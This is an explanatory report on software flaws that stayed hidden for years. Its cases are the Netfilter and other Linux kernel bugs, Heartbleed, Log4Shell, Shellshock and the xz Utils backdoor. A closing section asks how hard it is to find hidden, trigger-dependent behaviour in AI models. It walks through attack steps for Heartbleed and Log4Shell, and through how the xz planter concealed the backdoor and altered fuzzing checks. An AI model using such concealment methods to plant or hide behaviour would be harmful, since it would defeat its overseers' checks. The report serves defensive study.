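# Long-undiscovered software vulnerabilities and backdoors, and what they imply for finding hidden flaws in AI systems

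## What a latent flaw is and how its hiding time is measured

A latent flaw is one that causes no visible failure when a system is in ordinary use. In software, latent security flaws get the most attention, because an outsider who learns of one may be able to read private data, take over a machine or shut it down. Some are mistakes, and others were put there by someone who wanted a hidden way in. Both kinds can stay in a program for years, even when the program is open source, meaning that its developers publish its text (the source code) for anyone to read, change and reuse.

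Linux is an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's memory, hardware and network connections. It runs on most web servers and every Android phone, and thousands of programmers have worked on it in public. In January 2006 they released a version with a mistake in Netfilter, the part of the kernel that firewalls use to sort network traffic. TechRadar's *Experts warn hackers can crack Linux firewalls using a 21-year-old security flaw* reports that the mistake went undiscovered until the summer of 2026, when Jérémy Jean of ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, found it. When someone sends fragments of a network packet with unusually long headers, a number that records a position inside the packet outgrows the space the programmers gave it and loses its leading digits. The kernel then misclassifies the traffic, and packets that the firewall should have stopped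 can get through. One severity rating puts the flaw at 9.1 out of 10. Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu version of Linux, gave it 6.9 because it judged that the flaw does not affect the confidentiality of data and does only limited harm to the system's integrity.

Several more old flaws in the same kernel became public that year. ITPro's *Cyber researchers sound alarm over a 15-year-old Linux kernel flaw* describes GhostLock, which dates from 2011 and gives any logged-in user full control of an unpatched machine in about five seconds. TechRadar's *Linux users beware* covers NFS2ROOT, a flaw from 2014 in the code for sharing files over a network. It can give control to a stranger on the internet. Dirty Frag is a pair of flaws that attackers can chain together, and Maruccia (2026), in *Newly disclosed "Dirty Frag" vulnerability left Linux exposed for nearly a decade*, dates the older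 one to 2017.

Journalists presumably picked these cases partly for their age, so we can learn very little from four of them about how long a typical flaw lasts. They do show that a serious flaw can go unnoticed for ten or even twenty years in heavily used software with public source code.

### Bugs, vulnerabilities and backdoors

*A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994) includes an example that illustrates most of the vocabulary. A cash machine compares the PIN stored on a card with the PIN that the customer types, and lets the customer proceed if they match. A dishonest programmer adds a few characters to that test, so that the machine also accepts 9999 with any card. The addition is a backdoor, a flaw that someone puts in on purpose so that whoever knows how to set it off can get hidden access or cause hidden behaviour. Landwehr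 and colleagues use the older word "trapdoor". Typing 9999 is the trigger, the input or condition that makes a latent flaw act. Until a thief types it, the machine works correctly for every customer, including the few whose PIN really is 9999.

Now suppose that the programmer is honest but forgot about worn cards, whose stored PIN reads as blank. If the customer presses Enter without typing anything, the machine compares two blanks and accepts them as a match. This is a bug, an unintended mistake in a program. It is also a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use to make a system do what it should not, because a thief could wipe the PIN from a stolen card and press Enter. A misspelled word on the receipt would be a bug but not a vulnerability.

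Some official definitions are looser. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *backdoor* as any undocumented way into a computer system, whatever the motive. This includes a grey area that Landwehr and colleagues treat separately, where a programmer means no harm but leaves a maintenance or debugging feature in the finished product that bypasses security checks.

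*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines the standard names for the steps from a flaw to its visible damage, which are fault, error and failure. A fault lies dormant until some input activates it. It then puts the system into a wrong internal state, which is the error, and a failure occurs only if the error reaches the service that users receive. In the Netfilter case, the fault is the undersized number, the activating input is the fragment with long headers, the error is the wrong position, and the failure is the packet that gets past the firewall. Many errors never cause a failure, because the system overwrites the bad value or never uses it. So a flaw can stay hidden because no input activates it, or because its activation has no effect that anyone notices.

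Accidental and planted flaws tend to stay hidden for different reasons. Landwehr and colleagues suggest that accidental flaws that survive testing are more likely to lie in rarely used parts of a program, whereas planted flaws are hard to find because somebody worked to conceal them. The backdoor in the compression software xz Utils, discovered in 2024, shows how much effort a planter may put into concealment. More testing and code review should reduce the number of accidental flaws, but they help much less against a programmer who knows how the reviewers work and can write code to get past them. Landwehr and colleagues were fairly confident that investigators could tell the two kinds apart in practice, since nobody writes a Trojan horse (a program that does covert harm while posing as something useful) by mistake. That argument is convincing for a whole malicious program but less so for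 a single missing check, which looks the same whether the programmer forgot it or deliberately left it out.

### Five moments in the life of a vulnerability

Measuring how long a flaw stayed hidden requires choosing a start and an end. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) identifies five moments in a vulnerability's life, which the Netfilter flaw illustrates.

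| Moment | What happens | The Netfilter flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | A change brings the flaw into the code | Linux 2.6.15, January 2006 |
| Found | Someone becomes aware of it | Summer 2026 |
| Disclosed | The public learns of it | Late 2026 |
| Fixed | The developers publish a corrected version | By late 2026, in eight versions of the kernel |
| Patched everywhere | The last affected machine runs the correction | Not yet in late 2026, with two Debian releases still vulnerable |

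Detection latency is the time from a flaw's introduction to its discovery by someone who reports it. For the Netfilter flaw that is about twenty and a half years. Code lifetime is the time from the change that introduced a flaw to the change that fixed it:

- detection latency = date found − date introduced
- code lifetime = date fixed − date introduced

Latency shows how well a flaw hides, but researchers mostly measure lifetime, because the moment of discovery leaves no dependable record. A well-meaning finder may stay silent for months while the developers prepare a correction, and an attacker who found the flaw years earlier has good reason to keep it secret. A vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers is called a zero-day. Code changes are easier to date because open-source projects use version control systems, which store every change, or "commit", with its author and time.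 Lifetime includes the time between discovery and repair, which hardly matters for a flaw twenty years old but could be most of the figure for one caught within weeks.

Even with dated entries, choosing a flaw's start and end dates can require judgement. Alexopoulos and colleagues count vulnerabilities by their CVE numbers, which identify records in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and one record can cover several mistakes. One CVE for the Linux Bluetooth drivers traces back to five separate changes made over eight years. Another Linux flaw was introduced in 2015 and removed about a year later, when a programmer tidied the code without recognising a security problem. A new feature brought it back six months after that, and it was fixed for good within a month. The researchers count from the earliest contributing change to the last fixing one, so their figure for this flaw includes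 the months when it was absent. They justify this by noting that many users run "stable" versions, which take in only critical patches and would have missed the accidental repair. By this definition, the average lifetime in the projects they studied is around four years.

Latency and lifetime cannot be measured for a flaw that nobody has found, so every figure for them describes only discovered flaws. Flaws that are still hidden may be older or of a different kind.

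The later moments don't always come in the table's order. Hyunwoo Kim, who discovered Dirty Frag, was working with the Linux developers and meant to wait before disclosing the flaw. But after an unnamed third party published a working attack, Kim disclosed it in May 2026 with no patch available. As Maruccia explains, administrators could protect themselves only by removing the affected parts of the kernel, which also disabled some VPN services. The developers fixed GhostLock in April 2026, but a security manager quoted by ITPro warned that several long-term versions of Linux were still lagging in early July. These delays matter a great deal to the owners of the machines, but they come after discovery and don't measure how hard the flaw was to find.

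### How people check open-source code

One of a project's maintainers normally reads a proposed change before accepting it, and auditors may later reread code that is already in use. Landwehr and colleagues thought that careful examination could detect most flaws in source code, but that much software never gets it. *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (Black, Guttman and Okun, 2021), written for NIST, suggests manual review for small pieces of code that pose a significant risk, typically under 100 lines, with specific questions such as whether the software asks for authorisation when it should. A reviewer with that question would spot the 9999 test at once. GhostLock would be harder to spot. Its root cause is a helper function that clears the record of whichever task is currently running. Later code called this function when it needed to clear a different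 task's record. Someone who read the function with only its original use in mind could easily have found nothing wrong with it.

Static analysis uses a tool to do part of this reading, examining the code without running it. The simplest tools search for any use of a function that programmers have agreed to avoid. More elaborate ones follow values through the program and look for an input that would break a rule, and Black and colleagues note that the best can verify that a piece of code faithfully implements a communication protocol. Unlike a human reader, a tool doesn't get tired, but it needs a rule or a pattern to check against. Passwords written directly into code are common enough that NIST recommends tools that look for them, though it describes these tools as only somewhat effective. One of them might well flag the 9999. Finding the worn-card bug would probably require a more specific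 rule about blank values.

Fuzzing, by contrast, runs the program. A fuzzer feeds it large numbers of generated inputs, often made by randomly altering valid ones, and watches for crashes. Many fuzzers also record which parts of the code each input reached, and keep altering the inputs that reached new parts. A crash is strong evidence of a flaw, and Black and colleagues list the near absence of false alarms as an advantage of tests that run the software. But a fuzzer that watches only for crashes misses flaws that don't cause them. A person who tries a hundred different wrong PINs on the cash machine has about a 1 percent chance of hitting 9999, while a fuzzer could try all ten thousand PINs in moments. When it reaches 9999, though, the machine shows a menu instead of crashing. Unless the tester has also told the fuzzer that only the card's own PIN should work, it will treat the backdoor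 as normal operation.

### The claim that many eyes suffice

The best-known argument that flaws in open-source code should be found quickly comes from the programmer Eric Raymond. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (Raymond, 1997) contrasts software that a small group builds in private with software like Linux, which its developers release early and often to a crowd of volunteers. Programmers still repeat his summary of the thesis, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." In the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, Raymond says more carefully that with enough testers and co-developers, almost every problem will be identified quickly and its fix will be obvious to someone.

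He gives reasons besides the number of people. Each new user puts the program under slightly different strain, and each co-developer brings different tools and habits of thought, so a bug that is deep for one person may be shallow for another. People can also search in parallel without much coordination. Volunteers select themselves, so those who send in a correction usually understand the program well enough to be useful. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, objected to an earlier wording. He said that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands it, and that finding it is the bigger challenge.

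Raymond also argues that if the claim were false, a system as complex as Linux, with so many people working on it, should at some point have collapsed because of undiscovered deep bugs. Instead, it ran for months or years without stopping. But this test only detects bugs with noticeable effects. A latent flaw doesn't affect uptime, and Linux ran well for two decades with the Netfilter mistake in it. Most of Raymond's "eyeballs" belong to people who run the program and report what goes wrong. When nothing visibly goes wrong, they have nothing to report, so only the much smaller number who read the code or deliberately attack it are left to find the flaw.

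Taken literally, the claim covers all flaws, and a twenty-year-old flaw in one of the most widely used programs in the world disproves it. A few striking exceptions don't refute the weaker version, that more scrutiny finds more flaws and finds them sooner. Testing that version requires data on whole populations of flaws, and experiments in which someone knows beforehand what flaws there are to find.

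### Why an AI model is harder to read

All of these methods of checking assume that somebody wrote the program, or at least that its instructions are there to examine. That is only partly true of a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Part of the model is a fairly short, ordinary program that mostly multiplies and adds. The rest is the weights, the numbers that determine what the model does, and there are often many billions of them. Training typically starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them slightly to bring the model's output on a huge set of examples closer to what its developers want, so nobody chooses the weights one by one. Some developers publish the weights, but a person who opens the file finds only numbers, with no line that corresponds to "or if the PIN is 9999".

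Older software has partial parallels. Landwehr and colleagues describe object code, the machine-readable translation of a program's source, as a good place to hide malicious flaws because people find it so hard to understand. But object code still consists of instructions, which a patient specialist can work through. A variant of their cash-machine example is a closer parallel to an AI model, where nearly everything of interest is in the data. If a system checks passwords against a stored file, the culprit can leave the program alone and add one extra password to the file. A reviewer could then read every line of the program, find all of it correct, and miss the backdoor in the file.

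That leaves running the model and observing what it does, along with research methods that try to work out what particular groups of weights contribute. These methods have to find hidden behaviour, meaning something an AI model does only under certain conditions and does not show in ordinary testing. Testers can feed a model millions of inputs, as a fuzzer would, but a misbehaving model usually produces fluent text instead of crashing, so a person or another program has to judge whether the output is wrong. Black and colleagues stress that verification always needs a reference, such as a specification or a list of known weaknesses. They list neural-network code among the kinds of software that need specialised testing beyond their recommended minimum, but they don't describe that testing. A cash machine can be checked against a short specification, but nobody has a nearly complete one for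 a model that people use to write letters, diagnose faults and argue about history.

The origin of a flaw is also harder to date in an AI model. A version control system can tie a software flaw to a particular change on a particular day. A training run may alter all the weights together, thousands of times, and often nobody can say at which step a behaviour appeared or which training examples produced it. Researchers can still measure the time from a model's release to the first report of a behaviour, which is a rough counterpart to detection latency. Code lifetime has no exact counterpart, because further training that suppresses a behaviour in tests is not equivalent to deleting a line of code.

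The record of hidden flaws is several decades longer for software than for AI systems. It includes dated cases, large counts of flaws, and controlled tests of how many flaws reviewers and tools can find. Nearly all of it comes from systems that people could, in principle, read, so it is unclear how much we can learn from it about hidden flaws in systems that people can't read.

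## Case reports of accidental flaws: Heartbleed and Log4Shell

Heartbleed, made public in April 2014, and Log4Shell, made public in December 2021, are unusually well-documented accidental flaws. Both were in free software that a handful of people maintained and much of the internet relied on. Other programmers reviewed the code containing both flaws before accepting it. Heartbleed then went unreported for about two years, and Log4Shell for more than eight.

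### Heartbleed: a length that nobody checked

Web browsers and websites encrypt their traffic with a protocol called TLS. Many of them use OpenSSL, a free library (code that other programs call on), to do this. An optional part of TLS, the heartbeat, lets one computer check that the other is still there when neither has anything to send. The first computer sends a short piece of text, the payload, and the other sends the same text back.

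Each request also contains a two-byte number that gives the length of the payload. An honest request might hold the five letters "hello" and the number 5. OpenSSL used the number to decide how much to copy into its reply, but never compared it with the size of the message that had actually arrived. Suppose that an attacker sends "hello" with the number 65,535, the largest that fits in two bytes. Leaving aside some padding, this is what happens:

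1. The server puts the request in its memory, beside whatever else it is keeping there.
2. It reads the number and sets aside room for a payload of 65,535 bytes in its reply.
3. It copies 65,535 bytes, starting at the letter "h". The first 5 are the payload, and the other 65,530 are whatever comes next in memory.
4. It sends all of them to the attacker.

Programmers call this a buffer over-read. The advisory from OpenSSL (2014) gives the cause as a "missing bounds check". The developers fixed it with only a few lines of code. An attacker could repeat the request as often as they liked, and US-CERT's *OpenSSL 'Heartbleed' vulnerability (CVE-2014-0160)* warned that the memory might contain login details and secret encryption keys. The attack also left no trace on the server, according to *Heartbleed (CVE-2014-0160) vulnerability overview* (2014). Durumeric, in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, estimated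 that up to half of all popular websites that use encryption were exposed.

*The Human Side of Heartbleed* (Schneier, 2014) traces the mistake to a German graduate student who worked on OpenSSL as an unpaid volunteer in 2011. A British consultant approved the change. OpenSSL released the first version containing the flaw in March 2012 and published the advisory and a corrected version on 7 April 2014.

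Two groups found the flaw within about two weeks of each other. Neel Mehta of Google's security team had found it by 21 March 2014, and Google told OpenSSL on 1 April, according to a newspaper investigation summarised in *Heartbleed Disclosure Timeline Revealed* (bennyboy64). Engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, found it on 2 or 3 April (accounts differ) while using a new extension of their fuzzing tool. *OpenSSL 1.0.1 TLS/DTLS hearbeat information disclosure CVE-2014-0160* (Eronen, 2014) confirmed that Codenomicon had found it independently.

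Schneier calls the timing an odd coincidence. Better tools could explain why Codenomicon found the flaw in 2014, since its extension was new, but not why Mehta did. He found it by reading the source code, which anyone could have done two years earlier.

Someone may also have found Heartbleed earlier and kept quiet. The Illawarra Mercury's *Google selfish over Heartbleed security bug disclosure* mentions a Bloomberg report that the US National Security Agency had known of the flaw for at least two years, which the agency denied. Researchers later searched stored network traffic for Heartbleed attacks and found none from before 7 April. Wheeler (2014), in *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed*, takes this as strong evidence against widespread scanning for vulnerable servers, but allows that targeted attacks were possible. This may slightly overstate the evidence, because the traffic records had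 gaps. According to SecurityWeek, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, one of the main contributors, had full records only for February and March of 2012, the same two months of 2013, and late January to April 2014, so they would not show an attack in the summer of 2013.

### The people and money behind OpenSSL

The obvious explanation for Heartbleed going unnoticed for two years is that hardly anybody was being paid to look for flaws in OpenSSL. Steve Marquess, who handled the project's finances, wrote in an essay reproduced by Zeus News that donations came to about $2,000 a year. ACM Queue calculated that this would pay for roughly 20 hours of a good programmer's time, for more than half a million lines of code.

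That comparison is a little unfair, because most of the project's income came from contracts. Total revenue had never passed $1 million in a year, but there was more paid work available than the developers could do, including about $100,000 of contracts that Marquess had signed and nobody was free to start. Customers generally paid for a particular feature or certification, and very few contracts covered general upkeep such as rereading old code. Only Stephen Henson worked on OpenSSL without another full-time job. Marquess thought there should be at least six such people.

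Heartbleed slowly brought OpenSSL more money and staff. In the week before Marquess wrote, about 200 people donated a total of around $9,000. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that supports open-source projects, then set up a fund with money from other organisations. The fund paid for a security audit and for two people to work on OpenSSL full time for three years. According to the Linux Foundation's *Answering the Call for Werner Kochs Everywhere*, the fund also made possible the team's first meeting in 15 years. By August 2023, OpenSSL was paying eight full-time consultants, mostly with income from just over 70 support contracts (OpenSSL, 2023).

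Everyone else also missed the flaw, which a shortage of maintainers doesn't explain. Marquess says the programmer who wrote the code had a good record and had co-written the heartbeat specification. Large companies and government agencies used the library, and academics had published many papers on its weaknesses. Any of those researchers would have been proud to find Heartbleed. But Schneier says nobody took the time to review the code after its release.

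These accounts conflict less than they seem to. *How Heartbleed could've been found* (Böck, 2015) describes the heartbeat as an extension that hardly anyone had heard of, though an attacker could use it on any server that had it switched on, even if the owner had no use for it. Many people may therefore have studied OpenSSL closely without studying the heartbeat, so the number of people who examine a program can be a poor guide to how many have examined a given part of it.

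### Why the tools missed it

Over-reads were a well-known type of mistake in 2012, and programmers routinely checked OpenSSL with tools meant to catch them. Wheeler's essay explains why each kind of tool failed.

Most commercial static analysers missed Heartbleed because OpenSSL passed the data through several layers of indirection before using it, and the analysers' rules of thumb could not follow it that far. GrammaTech's analyser could have tracked data from the network connection onwards, but the company left that option off because it was too slow. When the company switched it on for the relevant section of code, the analyser found the flaw. Wheeler does not count this as a success, since someone had to know where to look. He knows of one analyser from the period, CQual++, that could find Heartbleed in its ordinary configuration. The evidence is a message from an anonymous user at a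 government laboratory, who also found the tool rather hard to run.

Ordinary tests missed Heartbleed because most of them checked that OpenSSL responded correctly to valid messages. Apple's testers had likewise tried mainly valid certificates on its TLS software, and they missed the "goto fail" flaw, also from 2014, which made the software accept certain invalid ones. Programmers sometimes measure how much of a program's code their tests run, but even 100 percent would not have exposed Heartbleed, because the flaw was a missing line of code. A test that deliberately sent a false length would have found it at once.

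Fuzzers send false lengths, but a program that reads too far generally keeps running, so a fuzzer could have triggered Heartbleed many times without reporting anything. The fuzzer needed a second tool to turn the over-read into a crash. One such tool, AddressSanitizer, had been available since 2012. It adds checks that stop a program as soon as it accesses memory it shouldn't.

Experts disagreed at first about whether this would have worked on OpenSSL, which had its own system for managing memory. An early analysis concluded that the system would hide over-reads from such tools. Wheeler and another programmer, Chris Rohlf, then read the memory code and decided that it would not, and the original analysts revised their paper. In July 2014, Christopher Celi of NIST sent a known attack message to a vulnerable copy of OpenSSL and confirmed that Address Sanitizer caught it. His test did not show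 whether a fuzzer would have generated such a message by itself.

In 2015, Hanno Böck, a journalist and security researcher, tested whether a fuzzer could find Heartbleed. He made two copies of OpenSSL talk to each other inside one program and saved the messages they exchanged when opening a connection. He then gave the first message to a fuzzer called american fuzzy lop as its starting point and ran it on the last vulnerable version of OpenSSL, with Address Sanitizer switched on. The fuzzer found Heartbleed after about six hours. Böck reports in a later set of slides, *Fix all the bugs*, that another researcher's fuzzer needed only five minutes.

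Böck tried not to use what he knew about the flaw, and his fuzzer had no information about heartbeats. But he knew that this version contained a serious over-read reachable over a TLS connection, which gave him a good reason to build an unusual test and keep it running. He admits that at the time of Heartbleed his fuzzer was barely known and didn't work well with Address Sanitizer. The experiment shows that a general-purpose method could find the flaw within a year of its disclosure, but it is weaker evidence that an ordinary programmer could have found it in 2012. Codenomicon found the flaw by fuzzing in 2014, but with a fuzzer designed specifically for the protocol.

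### Log4Shell: a feature that did what it was built to do

Most large programs keep a log, a record of events such as failed logins and error messages. Log4j is a free library that keeps logs for programs written in Java. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) is the fullest account of the library's best-known flaw. The US government set up the Board to investigate major security incidents, and this was its first case.

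If a message contains a placeholder in a certain format, Log4j looks up the corresponding value, such as the version of Java in use, and replaces the placeholder with it in the log. In July 2013, a member of the open-source community asked for a new kind of lookup and supplied the code for it. The new lookup used JNDI, a standard part of Java that fetches data and program objects by name, including from other computers. The Log4j team reviewed the code and accepted it on 18 July.

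Log4j looked for placeholders in the whole message, including any text that came from strangers. An attack could go like this:

1. The attacker types a placeholder into a website's username box. It asks for a JNDI lookup and gives the address of a server that the attacker controls.
2. The login fails, and the website's program asks Log4j to record the username.
3. Log4j recognises the placeholder and passes the address to JNDI.
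4. JNDI contacts the attacker's server, which directs it to a piece of Java code.
5. The website's computer loads the code and runs it.

The attacker could use any logged text in place of the username. The attacker needed no password, and nobody had to click on anything. NIST gave the flaw a severity score of 10 out of 10.

An engineer at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, reported Log4Shell to Apache on 24 November 2021. Its detection latency was eight years and four months, measured from when the team accepted the feature. Apache's developers corrected the code on 5 December and released the fix on 10 December, sooner than planned, because a Chinese security company had posted about the flaw the day before.

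The developers had worked on the fix in public, as open-source projects often do, and from 29 November anyone could read the proposed changes. The Board thought it reasonable to suppose that someone had worked out the flaw from a preliminary version of the fix, but could not verify this. Within five days of the disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts per second to exploit the flaw.

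As with Heartbleed, it matters whether somebody had quietly found Log4Shell earlier. The earliest known use was on 1 December 2021, a week after the engineer's report, and the company that observed it thought someone was testing the engineer's own demonstration. The Board examined classified as well as public information and found no other use before 9 December. This is better evidence than the scattered traffic records for Heartbleed, but it still depends on somebody having noticed and recorded an attack.

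### Eight years of partial warnings

The dangerous half of Log4Shell was public knowledge for years. The Board lists four pieces of research that described the risks of JNDI or of related Java features:

- In 2015, a conference talk showed how attackers could run their own code by getting a Java program to rebuild objects from untrusted data.
- In 2016, Alvaro Muñoz and Oleksandr Mirosh demonstrated at Black Hat, a large security conference, that attackers could run code through JNDI lookups.
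- In 2017, a study of Java libraries described further ways to abuse JNDI.
- In 2019, another researcher described a method of attack that involved supplying a malicious JNDI address.

After 2016, a person needed to know only two public facts to find Log4Shell, that it was dangerous to let a stranger choose the address for a JNDI lookup and that Log4j let strangers do so. There is no record of anyone combining them before November 2021. People who used Log4j had little reason to follow research on JNDI, and perhaps few of the researchers expected a logging library to contact other computers.

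All of this research came after the team had accepted the feature, so the reviewers in 2013 could not have learned from it. The Board still concluded that a focused review at the time, by someone with enough experience of the security implications of JNDI, could have identified the problem, but that the volunteers didn't have the resources for one. Apache's developers told the Board that automated security testing would not have caught the flaw, though an extensive audit might have. They all made these judgements in hindsight, knowing what a reviewer should have asked. The developers also had some interest in describing the flaw as hard to catch, although the way it works makes their claim plausible.

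Log4j's popularity didn't help much in finding the flaw. Programmers downloaded it 28.6 million times between August and November 2021, and almost 7,000 other open-source projects depended on it. But many of the people running it didn't know they had it, because it came inside other products. Once the flaw was famous, specialists started reading the code, and by 28 December they had reported four more vulnerabilities. One of these came from an incomplete fix for the first flaw, so not all four were old. Still, finding them so quickly fits the weaker version of Raymond's claim about eyeballs, that more scrutiny finds more flaws. It also suggests that few people had been reading this code with security in mind.

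### A missing check and a dangerous combination

Heartbleed violated the protocol's specification, which made clear that a request's stated length should match its contents. A careful tester could have derived the right test from that document without thinking of the attack. Detecting the flaw with Address Sanitizer didn't even require the specification, because reading past the end of a block of memory is wrong in any program.

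Log4Shell broke no rule of this kind. Log4j performed JNDI lookups, as the person who requested the feature wanted, and JNDI fetched whatever the lookup specified. A tester who compared the feature with the original request would have passed it, and a fuzzer that checks for crashes would have found none, because the program logged odd messages and kept running. Java already prevents a program from reading past the end of its memory, but that protection made no difference here.

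Log4Shell can also be described as a missing check. One explanation the Board quotes is that Log4j used JNDI without properly validating requests. But in 2013 the developers had no indication that this check was necessary. To see the need for it, someone had to imagine an attacker's text reaching the log and then trace it through two pieces of software written by different people. Better tools and more testing could have made that kind of imagination unnecessary for Heartbleed, but it is much less clear that they could have done so for Log4Shell.

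### Four more long-hidden flaws

Other well-known flaws went unnoticed for different reasons. In 2006, a maintainer of Debian, a popular version of Linux, removed some code from its copy of OpenSSL because it triggered warnings from a memory-checking tool. That code supplied most of the randomness for encryption keys. Afterwards, a given type of key on a given type of machine could take only 32,768 values, few enough for an attacker to try them all.

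Shellshock was a flaw in Bash, the program that interprets typed commands on most Linux machines. Bash let users store small functions in its settings, and it also ran any commands that followed a function in a setting. This did little harm in 1989, but web servers later began to pass text from visitors to Bash as settings, which let strangers run commands on the server.

The other two flaws were in sudo and pkexec, programs that let approved users do particular tasks with an administrator's powers. Each flaw let anyone with an ordinary account take full control of the machine. The pkexec flaw is known as PwnKit.

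| Flaw | Introduced | Made public | Finder | Why it stayed silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debian's weak keys | 2006 | May 2008 | Luciano Bello, a Debian developer | Each key worked and looked random, and repeats showed up only when someone compared many keys |
| Shellshock | 1989 | September 2014 | Stéphane Chazelas, a Unix specialist | Ordinary settings had no commands after a function |
| The sudo flaw | 2011 | January 2021 | Qualys, a security company | It needed an unusual way of starting the program and an input ending in a single backslash |
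| PwnKit | 2009 | January 2022 | Qualys | It needed someone to start the program with an empty list of inputs, but the list normally includes at least the program's own name |

The sudo flaw resembles GhostLock, the Linux flaw whose root cause was a helper function that later code used in a new setting. One part of sudo added backslashes to its input and another part removed them. The second part relied on the first having added them, which it had unless a user started the program in one particular way. Either part would probably have looked fine to someone who read only that part.

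Debian's weak keys show how responding to a tool's warning can introduce a flaw. A memory checker correctly flagged unusual code, but the maintainer's change in response created a far worse problem than the one reported. Testing a single key could not have revealed the damage, because each key encrypted and decrypted correctly.

### What individual cases can establish

A good case report can explain why a flaw went undetected, often in enough detail for others to check the explanation, as Böck did by running his fuzzer on the old code. It can also disprove a general claim. Heartbleed, for example, showed that a security library used all over the world can still contain a simple mistake.

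Case reports are much less useful for judging how common such flaws are. People write them about flaws that did or could have done great damage, not about mistakes that a colleague caught the next morning. A flaw also doesn't need to be especially old to become famous. Heartbleed lasted two years, well short of the average vulnerability lifetime of about four years that Alexopoulos and colleagues calculated for the projects they studied.

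Schneier and Marquess disagree about whether Heartbleed was surprising, and the case reports don't settle the question. Schneier finds it amazing that no one caught a mistake that looks obvious in retrospect. Marquess, who had watched a few overworked people maintain the code for years, found it more puzzling that this hadn't happened more often. To decide between these views, we would need to know how many similarly severe flaws OpenSSL had contained and how quickly people had found the others.

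## Case report of a planted flaw: the xz Utils backdoor

Xz Utils is a free set of tools for compressing files, and much of Linux depends on it, including the programs that install other software. In February 2024, one of its two maintainers released a version containing a backdoor. On an affected server, anyone with a certain secret key could run any command without logging in. Andres Freund, a database programmer at Microsoft, found the backdoor about five weeks later while working on something else. By then, it had spread mostly to test versions of Linux.

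Nobody tried to hide Heartbleed or Log4Shell, but whoever planted the xz backdoor could choose where to put it, study the checks it would have to pass, and change some of them beforehand.

### How "Jia Tan" became a maintainer

Lasse Collin had maintained xz Utils since 2009, unpaid and mostly alone. On 29 October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small first patch, which added a settings file for text editors. The name is presumably a pseudonym, and several people may have shared it. Cox (2024) writes in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* that this patch and the ones that followed seem fine even in retrospect.

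The pressure on Collin began in April 2022, when a newcomer called Jigar Kumar complained on the project's mailing list that one of Jia Tan's patches was still waiting, although Collin had already accepted four others. In May, a second newcomer, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of the software. Collin apologised for being slow and mentioned that Jia Tan might have a bigger role in future. "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer," Kumar wrote in June. Collin answered that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that the project was an unpaid hobby. Ens said he was sorry to hear it and suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. By the end of June, Collin was describing Jia Tan as practically a co-maintainer.

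Kumar and Ens were probably sock puppets, accounts that someone runs under false names to create the appearance of support. *Closing the Chain* (2025) calls them suspected sock puppets, and Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs's observation that many of the email addresses involved had never appeared elsewhere on the internet, even in stolen data. This evidence is circumstantial, and Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, examined the project's emails and code changes and found no direct link between the accounts.

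By the end of December 2022, Jia Tan could add changes to xz Utils without Collin's help, and in March 2023 Jia Tan first published a release. Przymus and Durieux sorted all of the account's changes by type and found that documentation and translations made up a larger share than program code. Jia Tan also reviewed other people's patches, answered questions and announced new versions. This work helped a tired maintainer, and little of it gave anyone a reason to look closely.

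It also hid the harmful work. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts more than 500 patches by Jia Tan across several projects, while Przymus and Durieux count eight malicious commits. A reviewer inspecting one of Jia Tan's contributions at random would have had less than a 2 percent chance of picking a malicious one. Even that figure slightly overstates how well random inspection would have worked, because all eight commits date from 2024 and xz Utils apparently contained nothing malicious for the first two years.

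Like OpenSSL, xz Utils was short of maintainers, which gave a stranger a way to take charge. Przymus and Durieux point out that, to maintainers, a patient attacker who does good work looks the same as an enthusiastic volunteer.

### Changing the fuzzing setup

Two changes in 2023 look like preparation. In June, an unknown contributor called Hans Jansen sent patches that used ifunc, a feature that lets a library hold several versions of a function, perhaps one for each type of processor, and choose between them when a program starts. The patches made one calculation slightly faster. They also let the library run code very early in a program's execution, which the backdoor later needed. Collin reworked the patches and Jia Tan merged them. The patches may have been innocent, but Jansen reappeared in March 2024 to urge Debian to adopt the backdoored version, and Cox found no other trace of him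 on the internet.

The other change concerned OSS-Fuzz, a service that Google runs to fuzz important open-source projects continuously. Jia Tan had become xz Utils' main contact for the service in March 2023, with Collin's approval. On 7 July, Jia Tan asked OSS-Fuzz to switch off ifunc when it built xz Utils, because ifunc supposedly didn't work with the memory checker AddressSanitizer. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) reports that an automatic check confirmed that Jia Tan was a listed contact who had contributed to the project, and labelled the request ready to merge. The request was soon approved. A Google engineer later explained that developers are free to decide which parts of their project OSS-Fuzz tests.

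Lins and colleagues say that the request disabled checks to help the backdoor avoid detection, but Cox says it may well have been harmless by itself. OSS-Fuzz probably wouldn't have caught the backdoor anyway. The service builds xz Utils from the public repository, which never contained the code that switched the backdoor on, and the backdoor stayed inactive in anything that didn't look like a login server. A more modest explanation is that the request kept a fuzzer away from the new ifunc code, which did turn out to contain an ordinary bug. Someone investigating that bug might have asked why a compression library needed ifunc at all.

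### Where the backdoor was hidden

xz Utils kept a directory of compressed files, including damaged ones, for testing the software. A note in the directory, written long before Jia Tan arrived, explained that people had made many of the files by hand, byte by byte, so there was no source code to consult. On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan added several more files. Two of them contained the backdoor in scrambled form, one labelled as corrupt and the other as a large valid file. A reviewer who opened the first would have seen meaningless bytes, as they would expect in a corrupt file. Freund later noticed that none of the project's tests in version 5.6.0 used either file.

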